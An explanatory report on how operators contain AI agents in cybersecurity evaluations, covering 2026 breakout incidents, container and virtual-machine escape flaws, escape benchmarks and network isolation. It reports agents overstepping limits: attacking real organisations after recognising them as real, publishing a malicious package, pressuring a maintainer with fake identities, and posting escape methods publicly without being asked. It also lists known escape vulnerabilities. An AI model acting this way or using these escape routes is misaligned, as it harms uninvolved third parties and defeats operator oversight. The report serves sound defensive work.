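# What counts as reasonable care in containing AI agents under evaluation

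## What is being contained, and why is it tested with safeguards off?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Before a model's release, its developer and outside testers run agentic evaluations, in which they give the agent a task and some tools, record its actions and score the result. Some of these evaluations measure how well the agent can break into computer systems. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the test environment, builds a target for the agent to attack and tries to confine the attack to that target. The operator may be the developer, a contractor, or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

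A standard of care is the level of precaution the law requires, in the circumstances, of anyone with a duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. What it requires of AI testing became an urgent question in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that month that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, and Anthropic then found that its own Claude models had broken into three more organisations during tests.

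### A capture-the-flag run

Much of this testing uses capture-the-flag tasks. The operator hides a secret string, the flag, on a machine, and the agent must break into that machine and read it. Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario and an objective but leaves it to find a method. Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network built for security exercises, where the agent may have to get through several systems in turn. According to OpenAI (2026), agents in one such test, which AISI ran in July 2026, had to compromise three connected environments to reach the final flag.

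*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepRed, a small open-source test system, in enough detail to follow a run from start to finish. DeepRed uses two virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. The attacker's machine has security tools installed, and the other holds the flag. A private network connects them. Together they form the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands take effect.

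A run begins when DeepRed boots the attacker's machine from a clean saved copy and connects it to the target. The opening instructions tell the model that it is a security specialist on an authorised penetration test, and give it the target's network address and the format of the flag. The model replies with text, either a command or a short program that issues several commands. The harness, the software that connects the model to the test environment, types this into the attacker's terminal, where it runs. After a waiting time chosen by the model, the harness sends back whatever the terminal has printed, and the model proposes its next command.

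This goes on until the run ends. The harness then saves the full record of commands and outputs for scoring and restores the clean copy, wiping out command history, temporary files and any credentials the agent generated. The next run starts from nothing. (A reset of this kind only reaches what is inside the sandbox. Anything an agent has left on the open internet stays there for later agents to find.)

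*Cybench* (2024), an older set of forty such challenges, describes the same loop formally. The environment's state consists of the attacker's container, its files and any task servers. A container is a group of processes that shares the host computer's operating-system kernel, a lighter kind of isolation than a virtual machine. At each step *t*, the model turns its memory *m*ₜ into a response *r*ₜ, which contains exactly one action. The action is either Command:*x*, which runs the string *x* in the environment and produces an observation *o*ₜ, or Answer:*y*, which produces no observation. After a command, the harness appends the response and observation to the memory, so *m*ₜ₊₁ = (*m*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ).

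In this set-up, only the string *x* acts on the environment, so an operator who controls where *x* runs, and what that place can reach, controls what the agent can affect. The model's only evidence of where it is comes from its instructions and the text the environment returns, and a simulated server and a real one both appear as terminal output. Anthropic points out that ranges commonly include realistic details on purpose, so a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence to a model that the exercise has ended.

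### The model usually sits outside the sandbox

In most of these set-ups, the model itself runs outside the sandbox. DeepRed's models ran on outside companies' servers, and only their commands entered the virtual machines. AISI builds its tests the same way with Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework. AISI's August 2025 post *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in as the model requests them. Everything that happens inside the sandbox should be started by Inspect.

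In Inspect, tool code, the agent program and the scorer all run in the main evaluation process, outside the container, according to AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation. Only the work they explicitly request through the sandbox interface, such as executing a shell command, happens in the container. So even when an operator cuts the container off from the network, the agent can still reach the internet through a tool that runs outside it, such as web search. DeepRed is set up this way by design. Its machines are on a private network, while the agent gets a separate web search from which the harness filters out the flag and known solutions.

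AISI has also run an agent program inside a sandbox. The program reached its language model through internal proxies, relay servers that were the only permitted way out. This layout needs at least one opening in the sandbox to work, and the operator has to defend it.

So the operator mostly contains the effects of the model's commands. The boundary also includes the channel that carries results back. AISI noted in 2025 that sandboxed agents might one day reach Inspect's own code outside the sandbox through injection attacks, in which output is crafted so that the receiving program treats it as instructions.

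### Why operators reduce the safeguards

Developers protect publicly sold models with classifiers, which are filters that screen user requests and model outputs to detect and block misuse, and they also monitor for abuse. A test with reduced safeguards leaves out some or all of these protections. Anthropic says this is standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes it as common practice.

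Testers turn safeguards off to measure what the model can do. If a filter stops the agent at its third command, the tester doesn't learn what the model could do for someone who got around the filter. Developers need the unfiltered result to decide how strong the filters should be, which is the reason OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives for the company's own tests. AISI also tries to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have, which in the July evaluation meant disabling classifiers and providing an open internet connection.

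"Safeguards off" can refer to different configurations. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack this training. Anyone judging whether an operator took enough care would need to know which configuration was running.

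Accurate measurement is a good reason to turn off filters but a much weaker reason to go without monitoring. A filter that refuses a command changes the score, but software that watches the traffic and halts a run once the agent reaches a third party's server doesn't affect the measurement of the intended task. Operators tended to go without monitoring as well, though Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of evaluation logs among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

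Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and that running without them is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inner protections, which are constraints that alignment training places on the agent's own behaviour, from outer protections, which are constraints built into the environment. The paper argues that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. This assumes that the agent will attempt the task as intended, which the paper considers the wrong assumption when the test is of the agent's skill at attacking systems.

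Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target inside it. Suppose the task is to find a subtle flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library, and the benchmark runs on an ordinary Linux system. Escaping the container may then be easier than finding the flaw. An operator who sets harder tasks for stronger agents therefore has to keep strengthening the environment too. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that even well-designed sandboxes can be breached.

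A sealed test environment is safer than one connected to the internet, but it is less like the conditions a real attacker works in. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that technology firms have kept their sandboxes isolated for a generation, and that security specialists are now debating whether to connect them to the internet. Realism is a serious reason to connect them, but doing so is riskier when safeguards are also reduced, because each change removes a layer of protection and relies more on those that remain. AISI's July evaluation made both changes at once.

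### Tooling, host and network isolation

AISI's sandboxing protocol, which AISI published alongside its toolkit, sorts the remaining layers along three axes.

- **Tooling isolation** restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code at all. A model that can only answer questions in text cannot scan a network.
- **Host isolation** keeps an agent that does run code from escaping into, or compromising, the computer that hosts the sandbox.
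- **Network isolation** controls which outside systems the agent can communicate with, including the internet.

Capture-the-flag tasks rule out most limits on an agent's tools, the first layer of containment, because an agent can hardly attempt one without a command line. Containment then depends mostly on host and network isolation, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. AISI ran its July evaluation in virtual machines to separate the agents from the rest of its infrastructure, and it found no agent that tried to break out of them. But agents still took 19 actions outside the scope of the test because the network was open.

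### Escape, misconfiguration and misuse of granted access

Containment can fail in ways that need different remedies. Suppose an operator asks an agent to steal a flag from a made-up parcel company whose servers exist only in the sandbox.

In a *sandbox escape*, the agent exploits a flaw to get past a boundary that was meant to contain it. For example, the operator has closed the network and checked it, but the virtual-machine software contains an unreported bug. The agent makes no progress against the parcel company, finds the bug, gains control of the host computer and reads the flag from the operator's own disk.

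A *misconfiguration* is a setup error that leaves open a route the operator believed was closed. Here an engineer adds a second server to the parcel company's network by supplying a new settings file. It replaces the default file, which had switched off the internet connection, and nobody tests the result. While looking for the company's depot, the agent logs in to a real courier's booking system. This mistake is easy to make. AISI warns that a custom configuration for Docker, a common container system, replaces Inspect's no-network setting, and that Docker Compose, the tool that reads the file, allows outbound internet access by default.

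The remaining failure is *out-of-scope use of access that was granted*, in which every technical boundary works as the operator set it. This time the operator deliberately leaves internet access on so that the agent can download software. The agent gets stuck, writes to a real employee of a software supplier, poses as a colleague and asks for a password.

The real courier and the real employee were both outside the task, so the agent's action was out of scope in both cases. An out-of-scope action can follow from any of these failures, or happen without any boundary being broken. The failures differ in how the route came to be open, and that determines which precaution was missing. An operator needs further barriers behind the first to guard against unknown flaws. Testing the connection before the run would have revealed a misconfiguration. Granted access needs narrower limits, explicit instructions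 about what is off limits, and monitoring by a person or an automated system.

The incidents of 2026 had different causes. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws to reach Hugging Face. At Irregular, a security firm that tests models for both Anthropic and OpenAI, an environment that should have been offline was online. In AISI's case, AISI had opened the connection itself. OpenAI also distinguishes between such cases, saying that the Irregular incident involved no sophisticated sandbox escape.

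These labels describe the environment but not the model's conduct. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it acknowledges that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real companies, but not why one of the three models kept attacking after recognising that a system was real.

### Who can be harmed

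The operator is most obviously at risk, since the sandbox runs on its machines. When AISI released its toolkit in 2025, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as the main concern at the time. The developer is also at risk, especially when it runs the tests itself. OpenAI's agents, for example, gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Both organisations at least chose to run the test, and can tighten or stop it.

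Strangers have no such choice, and an agent can affect them without targeting them. In one of Anthropic's cases, the agent published a malicious software package to attack a fictional company, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security firm that the agent did not know existed when it uploaded the package. Agents can also target individuals. During AISI's evaluation, an agent used fake identities to press the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the attempt failed because a human reviewer refused it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Strangers may also never learn that a test reached them. Claude models broke into three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time it published had noticed the intrusion.

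## How well do containers and virtual machines hold an agent?

The boundary around the computer that runs a test agent's commands is the first protection for people the agent might harm. For decades, security engineers have confined programs they do not trust, and operators mostly use the same tools to confine agents. A Stanford lecture on isolation lists AI agents as untrusted code, alongside mobile apps and browser extensions. But an agent can search for a way out by itself for hours and write whatever programs it needs.

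### From a shared kernel to a separate machine

As barriers, containers and virtual machines differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel an agent's programs can reach. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Other programs access these by sending the kernel requests called system calls.

An agent in a container can reach much of the host's kernel, because the container's processes run directly on it. The kernel restricts those processes. Namespaces give them their own view of the file system, the network and other running programs, so they cannot see most of the host. Control groups cap the memory and processor time they can use. System-call filters reject requests that ordinary software seldom makes. Since the same kernel enforces these rules and serves the container's requests, a single flaw in it can be enough for an escape. A flaw in the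 container runtime, the program that sets up and starts containers, can also be enough, as can a setting that gives the container too much access.

Containers are popular because they start almost at once, run at close to full speed and accept most Linux software, though a tester can't use them to run a different kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers. It also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which cautions that this kind of separation is generally too weak to be a security boundary on its own. The NCSC's minimum is a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, with containers inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

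A user-space kernel is a substitute kernel that runs between the container and the host. Google's gVisor, for example, is an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself and passes a much narrower set of requests to the real kernel. To escape, an agent has to find a flaw in gVisor and then, usually, another in the host's kernel or in the restrictions around gVisor. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls, and software that depends on unusual kernel features may not run. Security tests also lose some realism, because a task built around a flaw in the Linux kernel won't work on a substitute kernel.

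A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and an agent can take full control of that kernel without escaping. To get out, it has to break the hypervisor or one of the simulated devices that connect the machine to disks and networks. A microVM has only a handful of these devices. Amazon built the best-known one, Firecracker, to run many cloud customers' programs on shared computers, and it starts in a fraction of a second. Marchand and colleagues report that the companies serving AI models at the largest scale typically use microVMs like Firecracker or user-space kernels like gVisor. But Firecracker's limited flexibility makes it a poor fit for the Windows office networks that many cyber ranges imitate.

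A full virtual machine can run those networks because it simulates an entire computer, but it takes longer to start and uses more memory. AISI's July evaluation and DeepRed both used full virtual machines. Even these lose some realism. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI switched off a group of Windows protections in its hardest cyber range because they worked badly inside nested virtual machines. A full virtual machine is more faithful to a real computer than a microVM is, but it is probably easier to escape because it simulates more hardware and so has more code in which an agent might find a mistake.

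An agent on a separate physical computer shares no kernel or hypervisor with anything the operator cares about, so it can get out only through the network connection or whatever else carries data off the machine. Such computers are expensive and slow to restore between runs, which is a real obstacle when a test needs hundreds of runs. *Guillotine* (2025) proposes a hypervisor designed together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage beneath it, so that an AI could not study the control software and later subvert it. It also proposes physical fail-safes of the kind used in nuclear power plants, such as devices that disconnect the network cables, or even flooding the data centre. The design is meant for a data centre that holds the model itself, and most test sandboxes do not contain the model.

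AISI's toolkit lets operators choose from this range. Its Docker Compose plugin is the easy way to start. The Kubernetes plugin simulates more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes, and the Proxmox plugin provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. AISI uses all three and has helped CAISI (the US government's centre for AI standards) and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt the open-source plugins. An outsider can't tell from adoption alone how strong a given test's boundary was, because the toolkit covers both plain containers and virtual machines.

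The case for preferring a microVM to a container rests mostly on its design, which lets the agent reach less code and so leaves fewer places for a flaw. Operators can also limit an agent through access control, which grants or refuses permission for particular actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on a shared benchmark, so operators have little evidence on which deserves more effort.

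### Known flaws and unsafe settings

Containers have a long record of escapes. A survey cited by Marchand and colleagues lists more than 200 weaknesses in the layers of software that containers depend on. The table below shows some of the best-documented weaknesses, most of them taken from the published exploits that Marchand and colleagues based their tests on. Rashidi checked the 2024 flaw against the US government's vulnerability database. The severity scores use the industry's ten-point scale, on which 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high.

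| Component | Disclosed | Severity | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker 0.11 | June 2014 | Not scored | A container could read the host's files | Docker 1.0.0 |
| Linux kernel, "Dirty COW" (CVE-2016-5195) | October 2016 | High | An ordinary program could gain full control of the system | Kernel update |
| runc (CVE-2019-5736) | February 2019 | High | A container could gain full control of the host | A runc version later than 1.0-rc6 |
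| Linux control groups (CVE-2022-0492) | March 2022 | High (7.8) | A container could escape because a permission check was missing | Kernel update |
| Linux kernel, "Dirty Pipe" (CVE-2022-0847) | March 2022 | High | A program could overwrite files it was only allowed to read | Kernel update |
| CRI-O (CVE-2022-0811) | March 2022 | High (8.8) | A container could change the host kernel's settings | CRI-O update |
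| runc (CVE-2024-21626) | 2024 | High | A specially made container could reach the host's files | runc update |

More escape flaws have emerged since then. The maintainers of runc disclosed three in November 2025. NVIDIA fixed serious ones in 2024 and 2025 in its Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors. Docker fixed one in August 2025 in Docker Desktop, its product for personal computers.

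runc appears repeatedly because Docker and many other systems use it to start their containers, so one mistake there exposes a large share of the world's container hosts. An operator can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported. Once an advisory is out, though, leaving the flaw in place is a decision, and one that is easy to date afterwards.

Many escapes result from how an operator configured the container and require no software flaw. The operator might run the container in privileged mode, which turns off most of its restrictions, give it write access to one of the host's folders, or leave Docker's control interface within the agent's reach. Updating Docker doesn't prevent these escapes, because Docker is working as designed. The fix is to remove the access and then check from inside the container that it is gone.

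In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model used an opening of this kind during a capture-the-flag test. It found that someone had left the Docker control interface on the evaluation host exposed, and used it to start new containers and read protected files. Marchand and colleagues recount the episode from the model's system card, OpenAI's published record of the model's testing.

Operators sometimes try to make up for a weak boundary with a denylist, a list of commands the agent may not run. This is a poor substitute because whoever writes the list must anticipate every way of expressing a forbidden action, while a kernel or hypervisor boundary restricts the action itself. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 real denylists from GitHub, 69.0% to 98.6% of which could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

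### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, most of them at AISI, released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure how well agents can escape containers. They soon had to revise the paper because newer models had surpassed its results.

The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a different planted weakness. Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, six the kernel, and four Kubernetes, the system that manages groups of containers. The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine and put the flag in the virtual machine's file system, so an agent that escapes the container and reads the flag is still confined. The agent gets a command line, usually with full administrator rights inside the container. The researchers tell it that it is in a container and that its task is to get out, but not which weakness is there. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long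 a specialist would need, with levels 1 and 2 meaning under half an hour.

In the original experiment, each model attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Many attempts cost about a dollar. The leading models did well on levels 1 and 2, where most of the tasks involve unsafe settings. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 56%. Neither solved any tasks at levels 4 and 5. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5 scored 50% and Opus 4.5 scored 49%, against 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku and 16% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

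These percentages depend heavily on how long the agent is allowed to try. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. The researchers warn that an agent that never exploits a weakness at one budget may still do so at a larger one. When told which weakness was present, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success rate on the hard tasks, while GPT-5 improved only at small budgets. A published advisory could therefore help a model like Opus 4.5, and so could internet access that lets it find one.

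A low score can also reflect a model's reluctance as much as a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks at the outset and, in 92.3% of its failures, stopped before its budget ran out. An operator who treated the 27% as a measure of the container's strength would be relying partly on the model's reluctance, which a different prompt or a helpful-only version of the model might remove.

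The revised paper also tests newer models, with a budget of 100 million tokens, forty times the original. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once on every task, including those at levels 4 and 5. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding. The researchers conclude that the models broke their own sandboxes while running destructive exploits. Some of the crashes took down the whole virtual machine around the container. The larger budget makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model itself. The distinction hardly matters to an operator choosing a container, since an agent in a real test may also run for a long time.

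The researchers deliberately planted every flaw in the benchmark, and all of the flaws were already public. They also ran no monitoring and excluded attacks on the hypervisor. The results are therefore better evidence about neglected containers, where a leading model will probably find the flaw at low cost. They don't show how likely an agent is to escape a patched and carefully configured container. Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

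The researchers' own setup also had holes. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. Two relied on default login credentials left in the virtual machine, and another on a kernel flaw that was present only because the kernel had been set up for a different task. The team removed the credentials and the unneeded kernel features, then read the transcripts of successful escapes to look for further shortcuts. These specialists were building a test of sandbox escape and had every reason to expect agents to look for weaknesses, but they still left default credentials in place. Less specialised operators probably need to do the same kind of check.

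### Agents against virtual machines

If containers are too weak, the usual advice is to use a virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test of this advice. A researcher at the security company told an agent, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber, to break out of a virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a file on the host. The virtual machine used QEMU, which simulates the hardware, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

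The agent first tried to exploit a flaw in KVM that had become public a few weeks earlier. No public exploit existed, so the agent wrote one, which crashed the host. Trail of Bits counts this as the first of three escapes, though strictly the attempt failed. The researcher then installed every update available for the computer's version of Linux, and the agent escaped by combining two flaws in a networking library. The library's developers had fixed both, but the fixes had not reached this older version of Linux, and one of the flaws had not been labelled as a security problem.

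For the last round, the researcher built QEMU and the networking library from their newest source code and left out the features the machine didn't need. The agent worked for about twelve hours, dropped several approaches and escaped again. It used four flaws across QEMU, KVM and the networking library. Three were previously unknown, and the kernel's developers had fixed the fourth without recognising it as a security issue.

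The evidence comes from one researcher on one computer, and the host was in some ways an easy target. It ran an older version of Linux, and its owner had switched off protections against certain processor flaws. The agent tried to exploit those flaws too, but the method was unreliable. The agent program also started outside the virtual machine, which could have allowed cheating, although the researcher could audit the final exploit for that. These limitations matter little to the last escape, because better patching would have removed only one of the four flaws, and that flaw had no security label to alert an operator.

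The same agent did not escape from Firecracker, though it crashed the computer through kernel flaws that the developers had already fixed. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but considers Firecracker a substantially harder target. The company recommends virtualisation software with as little exposed code as possible, a version of Linux that receives fixes quickly, a fresh environment for each use, limits on how long an agent can run, and active monitoring. The Firecracker result is from August 2026 and applies to one model, so an operator testing a stronger one would have to repeat the experiment.

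According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, testers put an early version of the model in a secured sandbox that could reach only a few approved services. They told it to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The case is weak evidence about hypervisors, because the restriction that failed was on the network. It is better evidence that an agent told to escape won't necessarily stop where the tester intended.

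By December, agents were also breaking through defences much stronger than those around most sandboxes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

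The agents were given only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the fictional company's research. To do so, they devised new techniques and built their own tools. Zorz reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy tests agents' ability to attack, not to escape. No agent broke out of the range, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and put no human or AI defenders on the network. The test is relevant to containment because an agent that escapes into an operator's own network finds an environment much like the range. Such an agent may need only a day or two and a few hundred dollars to get past security controls that nobody is watching.

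An error in the setup of the range's router also let the agents reach protected internal services sooner than AISI had intended. AISI had built the range with SpecterOps, a security company, and the NCSC had helped to review its security architecture. The error did no harm in a closed exercise, but the same sort of error on the outer boundary of a sandbox would be the kind of misconfiguration that let agents out earlier in the year.

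### Can sandboxing be enough?

In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the well-known security writer Schneier (2026) endorses the Trail of Bits experiment and says of using a virtual machine to hold an agent, "It won't work." Trail of Bits itself concludes only that an ordinary, off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough, and it recommends a better one.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sets out to assess the wider argument, starting from the incidents at OpenAI. Agents there first got out through unknown flaws in a package server, their only permitted route to the internet. OpenAI later rebuilt that server but left unpatched a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

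A pessimist could conclude from those facts that a useful sandbox always needs an opening that runs software, and that software always has flaws. A more hopeful reading is that OpenAI's sandbox failed partly because its operator neglected ordinary precautions, so the incident doesn't show how well a properly maintained sandbox could contain an agent.

The usual answer to pessimism about containment is to add layers, so that one flaw is not enough for an escape. The Trail of Bits experiment gives this some support. The agent found a flaw in a printing service on the host, but a separate access policy kept it from reaching the files it needed. It found another flaw in the code that draws a virtual machine's display, but could not use it because the machine was running without a display. These precautions took the researcher almost no effort and each closed off a route, though the agent still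 got out by others.

How much an extra layer helps depends on what it shares with the layers already there. Suppose two layers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a test. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that half of each layer's risk comes from a component they have in common, such as the host's kernel. A flaw there defeats both layers at once, and the chance of an escape is about 1 in 200, fifty times higher. In general, an escape is at least as likely as the failure of any component on which every layer depends. (The numbers are invented. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and they change with each new model.)

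Real sandboxes share many points of failure. Firecracker and QEMU both use KVM on Linux, so an operator who replaces one with the other still depends on the same part of the kernel. Running a container inside a virtual machine is better, because the container relies on the virtual machine's kernel and the virtual machine relies on the host's. But this protection is weaker if the same password gives access to both, as with the default credentials in SandboxEscapeBench. The same engineer may also configure every layer, and one late update may leave them all exposed. An operator who claims several layers of protection should therefore be able to name what those layers have in common.

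Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a test for an environment whose security nobody can prove. The operator tells an agent to attack the test environment and sets a budget, for example $10,000. If the agent hasn't broken in by the time the money runs out, the operator treats the environment as effectively secure. This replaces a judgement about design with a result that others can repeat, though Abdelnabi and colleagues don't regard it as a guarantee. At the costs Zorz reports, $10,000 would pay for about sixty median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy. The same sum will buy a stronger attack next year, so the budget has to be revised as models improve.

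The risk also depends on how much damage an agent could do if it escaped, not only on how likely it is to escape. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which is about everyday use and not evaluations, separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Anthropic says that better safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. A boundary that is adequate for a weak agent on an isolated computer can therefore be inadequate for a strong one running next to a company's research cluster.

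Some of the disagreement is about whether to focus on containment at all. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the AI safety community has largely seen the year's incidents as a crisis of alignment, meaning that the fault lies in what the agents were trying to do. They look for a middle ground between that view and the one common in cybersecurity. Rashidi argues for keeping containment even if alignment improves, because a perfectly aligned model can still take a dangerous action when nothing external limits what it can do. One study in Rashidi's review found that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts.

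A stronger hypervisor doesn't stop an agent from affecting outside systems through access it already has. The Coalition for Secure AI has listed cases from 2026 in which agents affected outside systems. In most of them, the agent used a network connection that someone had given it on purpose or left open by mistake, and it never escaped a sandbox.

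## How is an agent's access to the internet limited?

If most agents that reach outside systems do so over an ordinary network connection, the operator's choice of connection matters at least as much as the choice of virtual machine. The options range from an isolated network, with no link to the outside world, to the open internet.

| Setting | What the agent can reach | What could still let it out |
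|---|---|---|
| Physically separate network | Only the machines in the test | A person who adds a link or carries data across |
| No route out | Only the machines in the test, on shared hardware | A flaw or a setup error in the rules that separate them |
| Internal mirrors only | The operator's own copies of software | The mirror, if it is connected to the internet |
| Approved destinations only | Outside sites on a list | Anything those sites accept, such as uploads |
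| Filtered internet | Everything the filter doesn't block | Any site or type of request the filter's author overlooked |
| Open internet | Everything | Everything |

A physically separate network is often called air-gapped. A sandbox that has no route out but isn't air-gapped depends on software rules to keep its traffic away from the operator's other systems. A mistyped setting can undo those rules, but it can't connect networks that are physically separate.

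Completely separating an evaluation from the internet is hard because the model has to run somewhere. A developer can run its own model inside the separate network, but an outside evaluator usually reaches the model over the internet. The sandbox may therefore be sealed while the harness, the program that calls the model, is online. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes this arrangement in Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations. Hawk's harness is trusted and has open internet access, while the sandbox has none unless someone grants it.

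### Installing a software package

Hawk is deny-by-default, meaning it blocks every connection the operator hasn't specifically allowed. For example, if an agent in a capture-the-flag task tries to install a Python library from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the install fails unless the operator has allowed connections to PyPI.

Routing rules apply to the request first and determine where traffic can go. By default, a Hawk sandbox can reach only the other machines in its own test and the service that looks up domain names. Hawk drops all other traffic, including traffic to other agents' sandboxes and to the cloud provider's internal addresses, some of which supply login credentials to programs that request them. To allow the installation, the operator approves two domain names, one for PyPI's index and one for the separate site that stores its files. Under Hawk's strict setting,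 only the person running the evaluation can approve destinations, not the author of an individual task.

Next, the install command has to turn PyPI's name into a numeric address. This lookup can itself let data out, because a query for an unfamiliar name normally carries that name to an outside server. In one Hawk configuration, the computer that hosts the sandbox answers lookups with placeholder addresses, so the agent never learns a real one. A program can also connect directly to a numeric address, so blocking lookups alone is not enough. AWS Labs, which publishes software for Amazon's cloud, blocks destinations in its agent sandbox at both the lookup and the network layer.

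The request then reaches a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that makes the connection on the agent's behalf. Hawk's proxy requires the requested name to exactly match one on the approved list. It also rejects an approved name that leads to a private address, because that might give the agent a way into the operator's network. For sites on the basic list, it accepts only the types of request meant for reading, with at most one byte of attached content. The agent can therefore download a library but can't publish one. If the operator approves GitHub, the agent can copy a project's code but can't send changes back.

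An operator can also put a package mirror between the agent and the internet. The mirror is an internal server that holds copies of packages, and the install command fetches them from there. If the mirror already has a copy, nothing needs to leave the operator's network. The operator can freeze the collection so that every model under test gets the same versions.

Finally, the mirror or the outside site may require credentials. An agent can do less damage with a read-only login than with one that can also publish. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Some credentials, such as the key to the model provider's service, shouldn't be in the sandbox. Hawk keeps that key elsewhere and rejects an evaluation whose settings include one, so an agent that takes over its entire sandbox still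 won't find it.

These controls reduce the ways an agent can send data out, but they don't eliminate them. METR points out that a read-only rule doesn't limit what an agent can put in the web address it requests, or what a site does when it receives the request. The same list of approved sites can also have different effects in different configurations. METR warns that in one configuration that uses microVMs, an agent can still send data to an approved site, for example by uploading it to a package index. The list alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent can publish a package, as one of Anthropic's models did.

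### Why the mirror is part of the boundary

Some mirrors fetch a missing package from the internet when an agent asks for it. Such a mirror is connected to both the agents and the internet, so an agent that takes control of it gains its internet connection. This can happen even when the rule that the sandbox can reach only the mirror works perfectly. OpenAI's agents first got out through a server like this. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, concludes from that incident and Anthropic's that the test environment is part of the security boundary.

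*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes three roles that OpenAI's package server played. It supplied packages, was a target for agents seeking more access, and became a shared memory where agents from separate runs left credentials and techniques for one another. An operator who assessed the danger of each run separately would have missed this sharing between runs. Raftari argues that any storage that several runs can write to needs as much scrutiny as a channel built for agents to communicate.

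An operator can avoid much of this risk by dividing the work between two servers. One collects packages from the internet and checks them, and agents can't reach it. The other serves the packages to agents and has no route to the internet. Agents can read from it but not write to it, and the operator wipes it between runs. The drawback is that someone has to stock the second server in advance. If a mirror must fetch packages on demand, it needs prompt security updates, its own short list of permitted destinations, and an alert for traffic to anywhere else. The network rules around the mirror matter as much as those around the sandbox, because only they limit an agent's access to the internet if it takes over the mirror.

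Services that look up domain names or collect logs need the same attention if agents can reach them. Tools that run on the model provider's computers, such as web search, page fetching and some forms of code execution, need it too, because their traffic bypasses the sandbox's network rules. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises operators to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access, and to leave it off in high-risk evaluations unless the evaluation is about that tool. A request that includes an image's web address can also open a connection if the provider's server fetches the image. Operators can set Hawk to reject such requests. The error message doesn't name the setting that would allow them, because the model under test may read the message.

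### Testing every exit before the run

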